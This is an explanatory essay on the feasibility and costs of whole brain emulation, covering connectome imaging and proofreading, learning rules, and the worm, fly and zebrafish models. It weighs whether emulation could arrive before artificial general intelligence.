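H01's proofreaders spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the website LessWrong. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, which is 150 million person-years, or roughly a week of full-time work for everyone alive.

The rate could be wrong in either direction. H01 is a thin slab, so its proofreaders corrected only parts of neurons, and whole neurons would take longer. But about 68 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small and could take less time.

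Even with better software, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about 9 million person-years, at the speed that Schons gives for PATHFINDER. At $10 an hour, that would cost about $180 billion. A human connectome therefore requires almost fully automated proofreading.

If proofreading were free, the imaging would remain. The memo gives three estimates.

| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes needed to finish in five years | Basis |
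|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam EM | 190,000 | 38,000 | Scaled up from an estimate for a mouse |
| LICONN | 900,000 | 180,000 | Measured on 0.001 cubic millimetres |
| LICONN with faster light-sheet optics | 16,000 | 3,200 | Assumes a combination that nobody has demonstrated |

The memo estimates that scanning would cost around $100 billion by EM and about $4 billion by the fastest light-microscope method. The EM estimate uses the most favourable speed for a mouse. Starting from Wellcome's 100 microscope-years for a mouse would raise the EM scanning time to 240,000 microscope-years, and starting from Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 200 to 250 would raise it to between 480,000 and 600,000.

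The $4 billion estimate depends on giving ExA-SPIM, the Allen Institute's fast light-sheet microscope, much finer resolution without slowing it down. It also assumes cutting the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each, which would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers a year to handle. The cut faces would total about 3.6 square metres, and if human tissue were as dense in neurites as mouse cortex, neurites would cross them about nine trillion times. Software would have to match the two sides of every crossing, and the memo's author found no good estimate of what that would take.

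Computing may cost far more than the memo's estimate. According to its appendices, which the author produced with Anthropic's Claude, segmentation would take one Nvidia H100 graphics processor 30 to 300 years and cost up to $5 million. But Schons's estimate for a mouse is one to two years on 1,000 processors. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so it would take 2.4 to 4.8 million processor-years, or $42 billion to $84 billion at the memo's price of $2 per processor-hour. The estimate in the appendices seems to be based on far too few calculations per voxel. Even with free proofreading, segmentation could therefore cost as much as the microscopes unless the networks become much more efficient.

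### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Suppose neuron C receives 20 synapses from neuron A and 10 from neuron B. If all the synapses are equally strong, A has twice as much influence on C. If B's synapses are three times as strong as A's, B has more influence, though the wiring diagram is the same.

The images contain some information about synapse strength. Schons describes a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who recorded from connected neurons in mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were stronger. Nobody knows how well this relationship holds in other brain regions or species.

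Receptors, the proteins that respond to a neurotransmitter, are harder to identify because different types look alike under an electron microscope (EM). Antibodies can mark them, but only one or two types per EM slice. According to the memo, four to six types can be marked in expanded tissue in one round of imaging, and up to 20 over several rounds.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin also complicate emulation because they spread more widely than ordinary transmitters and change how neurons respond to their inputs. The same circuit can therefore behave differently when an animal is hungry or asleep. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of these chemicals, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Nearly all brain models omit neuromodulators.

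The most serious gap may be in learning. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes or hours, and some appear or disappear over days. A connectome records their state at death but not the rules by which they change, so most models keep their strengths fixed. By the memo's estimate, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory.

Finding the rules is difficult because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys it. Researchers would have to grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and preserve them at different times to see what had changed. Each neuron would provide one measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

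Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Early work established a basic timing rule for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings. But nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types. A million measurements would provide 1,000 to 10,000 per type, which might be too few if the rules also depend on hormones, sleep and the activity of neighbouring cells.

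Small mistakes in an emulation's learning rules could matter. Drugs such as benzodiazepines impair memory with fairly subtle chemical changes, whereas people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. According to the memo, this suggests that an emulation with such mistakes might start out normal and then drift away from the original.

### The worm objection

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but no one has yet built a convincing digital worm. Sceptics question why emulation should succeed with millions of neurons if 302 are too hard.

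Attempts to emulate the worm have been limited so far. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in the 2010s, combined the wiring diagram with models of the worm's muscles and body. A later Chinese model, BAAIWorm, moves its simulated body towards simulated chemicals. Schons calls the behaviour of these models limited and often inaccurate. BAAIWorm cannot learn, because its synapses have fixed strengths.

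Schons replies that researchers always needed more than the wiring. To set the strengths and response speeds in a model, they need recordings from living neurons, and the worm is surprisingly hard to record. The best recordings cover about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls. Its head swings by nearly twice its width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The best data total tens of hours from 284 worms, mostly at ten images per second or fewer.

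OpenWorm's organisation was also a problem. It lists about 125 contributors after a decade, and it relied on data that other laboratories had collected for their own purposes, so it could not choose which experiments were run next.

This reply explains the worm's case well, but it weakens the argument from falling connectome costs. If the worm project stalled for lack of recordings, emulating a mouse from a cheap connectome will run into the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers can record only 1% to 2% of a mouse's neurons at once, and Schons expects whole-brain recordings to take 20 to 50 years to catch up with connectomes.

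Schons proposes training a network to predict a neuron's activity from its structure, using small volumes of tissue in which researchers have measured both. He calls the idea speculative and unproven, and testing it would cost an estimated $50 million to $100 million. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes the gap between wiring maps and activity recordings as widening.

### Models built on the fly connectome

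The fly provides the best evidence of what wiring alone can predict. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire connectome. Each model neuron's firing depended on its inputs, the strength of each connection, and whether that connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

The team activated the taste neurons that respond to sugar and let the signals spread through the network. According to Schons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the circuits for feeding and grooming. This is impressive for a model with such simple neurons, and it suggests that the pattern of connections carries much of the information needed for some short, reflex-like actions.

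Those actions are also among the easiest to model. They take seconds, so learning and hormones probably matter less than in other behaviour. Most of the model brain was silent during the test. The model did not fly, court, fight or learn, and it had no body. NeuroMechFly, a separate model of the fly's body, can walk and groom, but in late 2025 its developers had not yet connected it to a neuron model.

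Errors in the connectome carry over into any model of this kind. For example, a wrong neurotransmitter prediction can turn excitation into inhibition.

Eon's later promotional page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, makes more ambitious claims. It presents a fly model with 139,255 neurons as the "first digital animal" and says a fly's brain has been brought back digitally. As evidence it cites the 2024 paper, which tested only a few behaviours. The memo's more cautious 2026 assessment is that fly models show promise in specific circuits, but emulating the whole animal remains out of reach.

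Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to have a verified connectome, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, connections that grow and disappear, and coverage of roughly the whole body. No existing model, including the fly model, meets all these conditions.

Larval zebrafish may soon provide a stricter test. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to different stimuli, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. Their benchmark, ZAPBench, scores models on how well they predict the fish's later neural activity from its earlier activity. Schons reported that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Comparing predictions made with and without the connectome would show how much knowing the wiring improves them.

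Larger models have less realistic wiring. A 2024 simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real-time speed. Its developers estimated the connections from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fraction of the real number. The simulation tested the hardware much more than any theory of the brain.

### Would emulation come before artificial general intelligence?

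*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that whole-brain emulation will not matter for it. Its author expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even optimistic dates for a human emulation fall in the 2040s.

The author also argues that AGI would not make emulation possible immediately. AI could take over the segmentation, the proofreading and the design of experiments, but it would still need to wait for physical processes:

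1. Working out how neurons respond and learn would take 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least one batch to derive the rules and another to check them.
2. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing its behaviour with a real mouse's would take another 2 to 4 months.
3. Scanning the human brain would take 2 to 4 months more.

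The steps have to happen mostly in this order because scanning destroys the brain. If the team found out afterwards that it hadn't labeled an important protein, it could not go back and do so. The steps take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo gives about six months as the very optimistic case and says more than a year is more realistic.

The schedule's three-month scan would need about 64,000 of the hypothetical fast light-sheet microscopes, and factories currently make a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year. According to the memo, manufacturers could probably expand production quickly because the instruments are fairly simple. If they could not, the scan would take longer than all the other steps combined.

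The memo's author doubts that a much more intelligent AI could find a way to scan a brain without slicing it. A scan has to extract petabytes of information, spread through 1.2 litres of tissue, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. MRI is thousands of times too coarse, and light scatters before it gets far into living tissue. X-ray imaging of a preserved human brain would take millions of years at current speeds.

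The argument is weaker for the experiments on learning. An AI might simulate the chemistry of a synapse instead of growing neurons, which would remove much of the waiting. This is impractical at present because simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine takes about 2,400 hours on one processor core. But algorithms have more room to get faster than neuron growth does, so the time this step takes could shrink the most.

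An emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that running one brain at up to five times human speed would take 20,000 H100 processors and cost $40,000 an hour. Almost any purpose-built AI would do the same work more cheaply.

### The case for spending more

All these dates depend on funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report argues that any new funder could therefore have an unusually large effect. It proposes projects at every scale, from workshops for about $100,000 to an international effort costing more than $10 billion.

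Schons would prefer to start with a fly or zebrafish project costing about $100 million. It would record and map around 50 animals, so that researchers could remove one kind of data at a time and see how much worse the emulation became. Before anyone spent billions on a mouse, the results would show which molecules and cell types are worth measuring. He also favours a single large facility over scattered laboratories, because each step depends on the others.

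*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* makes a more ambitious case, motivated by concern about the dangers of AI. If researchers already had complete human connectomes when they came to understand the brain well enough to build AI that works like it, the same understanding might let them build emulations almost immediately after such AI. A connectome alone would not be enough, according to the essay, because it leaves out glia and much else.

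The memo gives a much lower estimate of the benefit from early spending. Its guess is that, on a ten-year timeline to AGI, the whole field would spend $600 million and bring emulation forward by two months. An extra $100 million would account for about 15% of those two months, or nine days.

This result depends almost entirely on the guess of two months. The memo assumes that nobody can work out the learning rules until AI is close to AGI, and that most earlier research will then be obsolete. If a well-funded programme could find those rules in flies and fish first, it might remove much of the 3 to 12 months that the memo allows for finding them. Nobody has tried, so there is little evidence either way. The memo also acknowledges that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, on the scale of the AI industry, could bring emulation forward meaningfully.

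Some companies are already trying to make scanning cheaper. Eon claims to have imaged 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain at a hundredth of the usual cost, and to be imaging another cubic millimetre every month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years, so Eon would need far more equipment to meet Schons's dates.

### Current forecasts for AI

Recent forecasts for AGI are much earlier than any of these dates for a human emulation. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that Legg, another co-founder, gives a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

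Measured AI progress has also been much faster than progress in connectomics. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time they take skilled people. At that pace, the length would double nearly 18 times in the 5.3 years that the cost per neuron has historically taken to halve. However, faster software does not make it easier to cut tissue, and the two trends measure different things.

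If Hassabis is right, AGI would arrive by about 2029, near the early end of Schons's range for emulating a fly. On the memo's schedule, a human emulation could then follow in the early 2030s, more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date. Someone would still have to spend around $10 billion on equipment to scan a brain quickly, when AI could already do most of what the emulation could.
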